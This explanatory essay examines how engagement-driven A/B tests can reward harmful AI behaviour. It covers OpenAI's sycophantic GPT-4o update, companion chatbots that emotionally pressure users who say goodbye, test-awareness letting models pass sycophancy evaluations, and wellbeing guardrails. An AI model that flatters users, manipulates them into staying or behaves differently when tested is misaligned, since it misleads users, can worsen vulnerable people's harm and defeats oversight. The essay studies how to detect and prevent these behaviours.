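None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy, so a model could pass them while breaking OpenAI's own rule against it. Fortune quotes the rule from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave: "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them." *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

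### What changed in training

The update was to GPT-4o, the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which scored whether a reply was correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. The weight of each signal affected how the model behaved.

For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used what it remembered from a user's earlier conversations, and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

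An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the primary signal, but 0.5 higher on the thumbs-up signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs-up signal 0.2, flattery changes the total reward by

0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06

Training still discourages flattery. If memory then lets the model flatter people about things they care about, and this raises the advantage in thumbs-up from 0.5 to 0.9, the total becomes −0.16 + 0.18 = +0.02. Together the two changes make training encourage flattery, though neither would have done so alone.

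OpenAI's evidence on memory is weaker than its evidence on ratings. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff examined the update after the rollback and concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Training on ratings and preferences also predated this update, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reprinted in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website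 where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because users liked the results.

### The test and the decision to release

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

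Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. A member of the team said it did too much to keep conversations going and was too extravagant in its praise. HH had passed OpenAI's offline evaluations and safety checks and won its A/B test, but some of the company's most experienced testers distrusted it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

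The two published accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, the release process had no reliable way to bring a specific concern to the decision-makers.

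The A/B result and the testers' objection were also compatible, because users may have preferred HH even if it flattered them. Running the test on ten times as many people would have made the preference more certain without showing whether HH was flattering them. Neither account gives the size of HH's gains, the number of users or the length of the test, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence was even that users preferred HH.

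A small offline experiment could have tested the objection. Staff could have given both versions the same prompts, such as weak business plans and essays with obvious faults, and asked reviewers who didn't know which version produced each reply to count the replies with unearned praise. If the share rose from 10% to 30%, about 60 prompts per version would usually be enough to detect the increase.

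### Release, rollback and OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

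Users liked HH in the test, but it drew public complaints after the release. The test recorded the average reaction of people who mostly saw their own conversations. After the release, people could compare screenshots and notice that ChatGPT was praising everyone, even for silly ideas, which made its compliments mean less. The people who complained were also not a random sample. The average user may have still liked HH, and users who believed the praise had no reason to complain.

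OpenAI's first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and said its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. It promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a release "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
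- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Some new versions might go first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change, which lets concerns about personality block a release, is the most important because it allows a qualitative objection to stop a version that is winning on every metric. Its effect depends on who makes the decision and what they stand to lose, as in the dispute over Amazon's sign-up pages. The people who raise concerns must be able to delay a release that others are counting on for growth for the rule to work.

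### The restored version was also sycophantic

OpenAI went back to a late-March version known internally as GG. It described GG's replies as more balanced, and they probably were, compared with HH's, but GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding.

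This exposes a limitation of A/B tests that compare each version only with the previous one. If the control group in the April test was using GG, as seems likely, even a good sycophancy metric would have shown only how much more flattering HH's replies were than GG's, which were already flattering. If each new version were allowed to raise the share of replies with unearned praise by up to 3 percentage points, five updates could raise it by 15 points without breaking the limit. A team can prevent this by comparing every new version with the same fixed reference, or by setting a ceiling on the share.

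### Harm reported over several months

HH was available for a few days, but the cases of serious harm that reporters and lawyers have linked to ChatGPT span many months. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH was released. His parents sued OpenAI in August. These cases raise questions about GPT-4o as a whole and about ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations, which OpenAI admitted could "degrade". They are not evidence that the April A/B test or the update that won it caused the harm.

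By February 2026 a California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or had mental breakdowns, including at least one who had killed another person. A victims' group had collected 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model for over a year, so it would appear in most such cases even if it were no riskier than other models. Some of these people might have become delusional without a chatbot. OpenAI and some experts say it is still unclear how much AI contributes to such illness. Other doctors argue that constant agreement can make delusions worse. That is plausible, but individual cases cannot show how often it happens.

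In spring 2025, OpenAI had little data of its own on users' psychological distress. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. Later that year, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, since some people in any population this large have such symptoms.

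A small A/B test would probably miss a change in a rate this low. If a new version raised the rate by a fifth, from 0.07% to 0.084%, the test would need about 570,000 users per group to detect the rise reliably, according to the sample-size rule. Among 800 million users, the same increase would mean 112,000 more people with such signs each week. Offline tests are especially useful for rare harms because staff can give the model hundreds of difficult conversations instead of waiting for them to occur in a random sample.

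### GPT-5 and the target for daily users

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main improvements. Experts who judged 677 responses to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an October update of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-safety group Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 safer in a comparison, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages.

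Many users hated the change and found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some users valued GPT-4o for reasons that an engagement metric would not capture. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Under the model of value and pull, warmth can supply both. It can comfort one person and can keep another talking through the night, so removing it for everyone would be a crude solution.

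In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in a message that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. It linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company can reach a target like this without flattery, by making its product faster or more useful. But the target gives every team a reason to prefer the version that brings people back, and OpenAI knew that HH had brought people back.

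OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, told the Times that the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it watches whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI had taken the same position earlier, in August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and that less time in the product is often a sign it worked.

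Return visits are a better measure than minutes, because someone who gets a quick, correct answer may well come back the next day. But OpenAI withdrew HH even though it had won on daily return, which suggests that a high return rate doesn't prove a version is useful. The rate is more informative when combined with a second measure, such as whether users solved their problem or whether independent reviewers found the advice sound.

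### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI kept training on user preferences after the rollback. In a December 2025 memo that declared a "code red", Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said ChatGPT should be at the top of LM Arena. According to the Journal article that Low reprints, training on such signals had greatly increased the number of daily users, and one person who worked on the model called the gain a "'wow' bump". OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and several safety systems, and that it had adjusted its training to keep that feedback from having too much influence.

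In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that their feedback had shaped the personality of its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 0.1% probably understates demand, because only paying users could select the model, and they had to do so from a menu at the start of each new chat. In internal meetings, staff also said that OpenAI was retiring the model because its potential for harm had been hard to contain.

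In a March 2026 interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), Turley was asked to divide 100 points among the metrics he used to judge ChatGPT. He gave them all to long-term retention, which he described as whether enough people come back in three months. He also said that no single number was enough and that the real measure was whether ChatGPT helped people achieve their goals.

Three months is long enough for some novelty to wear off and for some users to notice they have been getting poor advice. But a company that releases a new version every few weeks can't wait three months for each result. It would have to keep a holdout group on an older version, or go back to judging by early return rates and hope they predict later ones.

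Turley attributed about a third of ChatGPT's growth to easier access, such as letting people use it without logging in, a third to features such as web search, and a third to better models. These are a manager's rough estimates, but they suggest that many returning users get something they want, because search and easier access have little to do with flattery.

OpenAI's safety tests have become broader since HH. In October 2025 the company added tests for unhealthy emotional dependence and for mental health conversations, and its *Addendum to the GPT-5 System Card* compares two successive versions of ChatGPT's standard model on its safety tests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes tests based on difficult real conversations, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* applies such tests to an incremental update. In April 2025 OpenAI had not announced HH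 in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

These tests guard well against replies that break OpenAI's rules. But their main score is the share of replies without forbidden content, and a flattering reply may contain none. In its discussion of alignment tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It reports signs that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so a model that flatters users only in ordinary conversations could pass a sycophancy test.

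Other developers have similar incentives. Meta, for example, judged new versions of its AI characters by how much people used them. Developers also compete directly for users' immediate preferences on LM Arena, where Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models shortly before Altman's memo. A company that trains its model to flatter less could lose votes there to one that doesn't, even if its users would be better off.

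### Companion apps that try to stop users from leaving

One complaint about HH was that it tried too hard to keep conversations going. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this behaviour just after the user has said goodbye, when it is easiest to recognise.

They first tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people checked every reply for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, or 374 of the 1,000 replies from these five apps. They found none in the replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing.

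The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot said that leaving would hurt it, demanded an answer, or hinted at something interesting the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, it wrote as if it could physically hold the user back or refuse permission to leave.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six messages chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

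| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and says they aren't going | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

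All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The promise of "one more thing" made them curious, while the other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many stayed polite while the chatbot pleaded with them. An A/B test that measures engagement by counting messages would include these repeated goodbyes.

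A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" message with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The message worked equally well after both lengths of chat. Curiosity rose by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, and enjoyment did not change significantly.

The comparison with a neutral goodbye probably exaggerates the effect of manipulation. "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer, while "I want to say one more thing" invites one. An honest question, such as whether the user wanted a summary of the conversation, might also have produced a few extra messages. The participants were also ending a paid task when told to, rather than choosing when to close an app. The experiments show clearly that one sentence can prolong a conversation by a minute or so, but not that it makes anyone dependent on the app.

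The study also does not show why the apps behave this way. A company may have written the appeals deliberately, or a model may have learned them from training on engagement or from fictional characters who beg their lovers to stay. Chai, which has trained its system to predict whether users will write back, had the lowest rate among the five apps that used these tactics. This counts against the idea that such training always produces chatbots that pressure users to stay, although four exchanges may be too few for the behaviour to appear.

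The "one more thing" message was the most effective reply and also did the least damage to the company. People who read it were no more likely to want to quit the app than people who read the neutral one. They did rate it as more manipulative, but De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of appeal. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they suspect manipulation. A company that used intention to quit as its guardrail would approve the "one more thing" message, even though it would catch a reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm.

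In an ordinary A/B test, the gain could look like the result of a better conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit goodbyes in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and the hint adds 3.4 messages each time, the average rises by about 0.4 messages. If conversations normally contain 20 messages, that is a 2% increase, which is larger than the gain from most successful experiments at big companies.

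A team can look for this pattern in its existing records. De Freitas and colleagues found the goodbyes by searching for 60 common expressions, such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". A team could run the same search on both groups in a test and count the messages users send after saying goodbye. If most of a new version's gain comes from those messages, the version has probably become harder to leave, and the team should not count them as evidence that it succeeded.

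## How to measure wellbeing in a test and give it weight in the decision

Counting the messages people send after saying goodbye can show that a chatbot has become harder to leave, but not whether those people slept badly or regretted the evening. To find that out, a company needs to measure wellbeing in both groups in the test. Suppose the language-learning company now has a model write each learner's evening reminder. More learners open the app at night, and the team wants to know whether those learners are better off.

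### Measures a company can use

| Measure | What it costs | What it misses | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or short survey straight after use | Very little, and answers arrive at once | Regret that comes later | Ask just after a success or a compliment |
| Survey a week later on whether the time was well spent | A longer test and fewer answers | Harm that people don't recognise | Survey only those who still use the app |
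| Complaints and refunds | Almost nothing, because the records exist | People who don't notice or don't bother | Make complaints and refunds difficult |
| Clinical warning signs, from questionnaires or conversations | Expert staff, validation and privacy protection | People who show no sign of distress | Raise the threshold, or train a chatbot to avoid the wording that a detector flags |
| Holdout of several months or more | An old version to maintain, and improvements withheld from some users | Effects of anything the holdout group also receives | Choose the outcomes afterwards, or stop early |

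A holdout is a comparison group rather than a measure in itself, so it works only together with one of the others.

Ratings given straight after use can be higher for conversations that may harm the user. Anthropic used an automated tool to find conversations in which its chatbot Claude might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing that a partner is manipulative. Among the conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. But the share was lower than usual when a user seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or value judgements. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

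False beliefs were an exception. People who seemed to have adopted one and acted on it still rated their conversations favourably, so a later survey would probably not have exposed the problem either. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the tool could only infer what they had done. Still, the results are a good reason to ask users again after a week and to include at least one measure that doesn't depend on their judgement.

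The team should also pick the people it will survey when the test starts, and later write to all of them, including those who have deleted the app. Suppose 900 of 1,000 learners would rate their time with the app 7 out of 10 and the other 100 would rate it 2, for an average of 6.5. If the new reminders drive away the unhappy 100, a survey of the remaining users gives an average of 7, although nobody's experience has improved.

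Answers to a specific question, such as whether the reminders were worth the interruption, will usually shift more after a change than scores on a general life satisfaction scale. But a specific question can miss effects elsewhere in someone's life, such as less time with friends, so a team with enough users should ask both. It should also keep the answers out of the model's training data. Otherwise the model may learn to raise survey scores without helping the learner, as Meta's assistant learned to get heart reactions by saying goodbye.

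### The arithmetic of rare harm

Because an average can hide severe harm to a few people, the team has to count cases as well. OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.07% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania can serve as the old rate. The basic sample-size rule uses that rate for both groups, which is too optimistic when the new rate could be much higher. A better version uses both rates:

n = 8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/d²

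Here p₁ is the old rate, p₂ is the new rate and d is the difference between them. For a doubling, p₁ is 0.0007, p₂ is 0.0014 and d is 0.0007, so n is about 34,000. For a 20% rise, n is about 630,000, while the simpler rule gives 570,000.

| Rise in the rate | Users needed per group | Extra people affected among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34,000 | 560,000 |
| 50% | 114,000 | 280,000 |
| 20% | 630,000 | 112,000 |
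| 10% | 2.4 million | 56,000 |

These figures assume that the company identifies every case correctly. Suppose instead that its detector catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. False alarms then outnumber the real cases it catches by about nine to one, and detecting a doubling takes about 300,000 users per group instead of 34,000.

A company with 800 million users can hold out 1% of them, or eight million people, which is enough to detect a rise of about 4% in the rate of severe signs if the detector is accurate. A company with 100,000 users in each group could reliably detect only a rise of more than 50%. Finding no cases in a small test is weak reassurance, because if none of 3,000 people shows severe signs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%.

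Smaller companies can look for milder, more common signs of the same problem. In Anthropic's sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300, and mild potential in about 1 in 60. Detecting a 20% rise takes about 570,000 conversations per group for the severe form and about 26,000 for the mild one. More are needed if some users contribute many conversations, because those are not independent. This approach works only if the mild and severe forms rise together. A change that makes a chatbot slightly more agreeable with everyone might raise only the mild form, while a change that affects only people in a crisis might raise only the severe one. A small company therefore also needs offline tests with difficult conversations.

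### Novelty, habit and users who leave

A two-week test can also mislead because people's reactions change over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions that differed in how much they tried to build a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the person. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the more distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because the novelty of the friendly versions had worn off and people had warmed to the distant ones.

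Attachment changed in the opposite direction, as people became sadder about conversations ending, and faster so with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, about one extra person showed this pattern. The pattern is based on weekly and daily ratings and is not a diagnosis of addiction, but it would count as a success in a test that measured return visits.

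Users also learn from what a company shows them. In a 2015 study, Google researchers Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang showed groups of users different advertisements for a period and then showed everyone the same ones, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned. Those who had seen worse advertisements had become less likely to click on any, and those who had seen better ones more likely. A short test would have favoured more advertisements, because revenue rises at once and users learn later. Google used the results to halve the number of advertisements in its mobile search.

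Facebook found something similar when it sent some users far fewer notifications. Its analytics staff reported in 2022 that these users opened the app less at first, but over about a year their use recovered and then passed the control group's, and they were more satisfied. A team that judged the test after two weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications. At Netflix, two-week and two-month decisions closely matched, which suggests that such cases are a minority, but two months might have been too short to show the recovery at Facebook.

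A subtler error arises when users leave the service. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) describes a model in which new users constantly arrive and some existing users leave in each period. In one simulation, a new algorithm raises the quality of recommendations from 0.25 to 0.44 for users the service had served badly, and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for those it had served well. At first, average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637 and the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%.

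But the well-served users would have stayed longest, and a slightly higher chance of leaving in every period eventually removes many of them. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period and then settles about 3.5% below it. Average quality also ends up lower, at 0.611. The model is deliberately simple and covers the size and mix of the user base, not wellbeing. A team can look for the same problem by checking whether a change is slowly driving away the people who had been most satisfied.

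### The sleep reminder experiment

Features meant to protect users need long tests as well. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to go to bed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 users whose feeds ranked these clips slightly higher between one and five in the morning with 100,000 whose feeds did not. The app stopped boosting the clips once a user had received one. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder during the week.

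Late-night use went up by 14.75% in the first group, and total use by 2.18%. The rise in total use faded after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the ranking system learned from the campaign that some people liked celebrity videos more than it had predicted, so it began to recommend more of them, along with related subjects such as games and anime. The feeds did change in this way, and the changes outlasted the boost. But users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, so a change in their habits may explain part of the effect.

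The experiment measured use, but not sleep, mood or regret. People who watched for longer at three in the morning probably slept less, though Luo and colleagues also see evidence that the feed had become better matched to viewers' tastes. The result may not apply to other kinds of reminders. A celebrity clip is itself entertainment, and TikTok's plain prompt after an hour of use did cut average time slightly. A company could exclude reactions to a safety feature from the data used to train its ranking system, and it should continue measuring after the feature ends.

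### Holdouts of a year or more

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects research with technology policy, has proposed making long tests compulsory. In *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a working group of sixteen experts recommends that platforms always keep some users in a holdout that receives no design changes for at least 12 months. Platforms would have to publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. For countries outside the United States, the group says platforms should also measure and publish the harm their recommendations do to at-risk groups.

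A long holdout can detect the combined effect of many changes whose individual effects are too small to measure. Suppose a company releases 20 changes in a year and each lowers wellbeing by 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting the effect of one change would take 640,000 survey answers per group. If the effects add up, the total is 0.1 standard deviations, which takes only 1,600 answers per group to detect. The team would not know which changes were responsible, but it could test the most likely ones separately.

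The proposal has drawbacks. Engineers have to keep an old version working for a year, and people in the holdout go without improvements. On a social network, their friends' use of the new version affects them too. Most seriously, a holdout from all changes would repeat TikTok's mistake of withholding a safeguard from people who might need it. A company can avoid this by giving safety fixes to everyone, but then it can't use the holdout to measure the effects of those fixes.

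The audit and publication matter because a company that runs a holdout privately can pick the most flattering outcome at the end or never mention the test. But they don't prevent harm during the year, because everyone outside the holdout already has the new version.

### What studies of use and wellbeing have found

To plan a test, a team needs some idea of how large an effect to expect. Studies in which people give up a whole service are a useful guide, because changing one reminder will presumably have a smaller effect on average.

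Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They reported in 2020 that deactivation raised wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. These users also spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news, and used Facebook less after the study ended. In larger experiments before the 2020 election, six weeks without Facebook improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04.

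*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for work and practical tasks. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (plausible range about 0.01 to 0.19), and that group saw other people in person more often. Some asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

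Random assignment makes the finding on loneliness look more secure than it is. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the other group. The study also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who valued it most.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on it more emotionally. But the participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may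 have led to longer use. No group went without a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

The randomized comparisons gave mixed results. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent on the chatbot. Both voices did slightly better than text on loneliness and dependence after the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the voices led people to talk for longer. People used the expressive voice longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but it did not produce worse outcomes on average.

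Other results are also small. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a month with relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional health compared with a month with distant ones (plausible range −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations). *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial with university students, tested a tool designed to help and found improvements of only 0.03 standard deviations in loneliness and 0.04 in belonging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that more intense use of social chatbots was associated with lower wellbeing later, even after accounting for earlier wellbeing. Spending less time with people in person explained only about 15% of that link. The users were not randomly assigned, so something else in their lives may explain the rest.

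Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, found that how people approached AI was more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and fewer than a third of them (624) again in September, and compared their answers with records of their use. The amount of use was barely related to wellbeing, while people who used Claude deliberately tended to be doing better. The study is correlational, so deliberate use may improve people's lives, or people whose lives are going well may find it easier to be deliberate.

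One can therefore reasonably argue that the worry about engagement is overblown. Giving up a major service for weeks changes average wellbeing by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and some of the comparisons show no effect. But most of these studies lasted only a few weeks, and their averages could hide severe harm to a few people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, so its effects may not show up in overall trends. The evidence suggests that a typical winning variant does little to the average user's wellbeing, but it is much less reassuring about people who are already isolated, ill or short of sleep.

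### A decision rule with a worked example

A company can take wellbeing into account by setting a maximum tolerated loss, which is a guardrail on wellbeing. The rule has four parts:

1. Before the test, the team chooses one main wellbeing measure, the date of the survey and the vulnerable groups it will check separately.
2. It sets the largest loss it will tolerate, on average and in each group.
3. It releases the new version only if the whole plausible range for the effect lies above the limit, both for users as a whole and for every vulnerable group.
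4. The company names at least two people who can stop the release even if the version passes.

Four weeks into the test of its new reminders, the language-learning company asks learners how they have been feeling. It sets limits of 0.03 standard deviations on average and 0.10 for learners who often practised after midnight before the test began. Under the survey rule of 16/d², the company needs about 17,800 answers per group for the first limit and 1,600 for the second to have an 80% chance of passing each if the reminders have no effect. It collects slightly more, and the share of learners who practise each evening rises by 6%.

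| | Answers per group | Change in wellbeing | Plausible range | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All learners | 20,000 | −0.005 | −0.025 to +0.015 | −0.03 | Pass |
| Late-night learners | 2,000 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 | −0.10 | Fail |

In an ordinary test the new reminders would win, but under the rule the company can't release them to everyone. It could keep the old reminders for late-night learners, or send the new ones before 9 p.m., and then run another test.

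Collecting more answers from late-night learners could narrow the range until it lies above −0.10, and the reminders would then pass. But the range would probably still lie entirely below zero, so the company would know that it was harming these learners. The company needs a limit because no test can prove that an effect is exactly zero, but it should not use that limit to justify harm that it has measured and could avoid.

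A team gains nothing by measuring badly under the third part of the rule, as with the guardrail on switched-off offers. With only 200 answers per group, the range would be about 0.2 standard deviations either way, and the version would fail even if the measured change were zero.

Requiring a version to pass a check in every group also blocks some harmless versions. If a team checks five separate groups and each check has an 80% chance of passing a harmless version, the version passes all five only about a third of the time. The team can plan to collect more answers, or check only the two or three groups it has the most reason to worry about. It does not need a Bonferroni correction to avoid false approvals, because a version has to pass every check.

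The strictness of the limits is a matter of judgement. The average limit of 0.03 is a third of the effect Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook, which is generous for a reminder. A limit of 0.01 would be easier to defend but would require 160,000 answers per group, more than most companies can collect. Even small permitted losses can add up over many releases, so the company should also set a yearly limit and check it with a long holdout. Neither average would reveal harm as rare as psychosis, so the company needs a separate check for it, based on case counts and offline tests.

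The named people are needed because no set of measures covers everything. They need more authority than the OpenAI testers had, whose doubts did not stop the sycophantic update. They should not earn bonuses for engagement, and anyone who overrules them should have to sign a written explanation. Moehring and colleagues would also make platforms publish the metrics they use to judge product teams, which would show outsiders whether staff have a reason to ignore a wellbeing result.

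### Is this paternalistic?

Under this rule, adults can still decide for themselves whether to practise Spanish at midnight, and they could choose to receive the late reminder. The rule restricts only what the company sends, and the company already decides which message arrives at eleven. A survey about whether the time was well spent also relies on users' own judgement.

Giving weight to wellbeing is harder to defend when the company overrides the user's own judgement. Someone with a false belief may be happy with the chatbot that confirms it, and a company that counts this as harm is putting its own view above the user's. This is easier to justify for signs of psychosis than for an evening of silly videos, so a company should use such measures only for serious harm. For milder cases, it can offer users a choice. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms let users pick between ranking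 systems, with at least one designed for long-term value.

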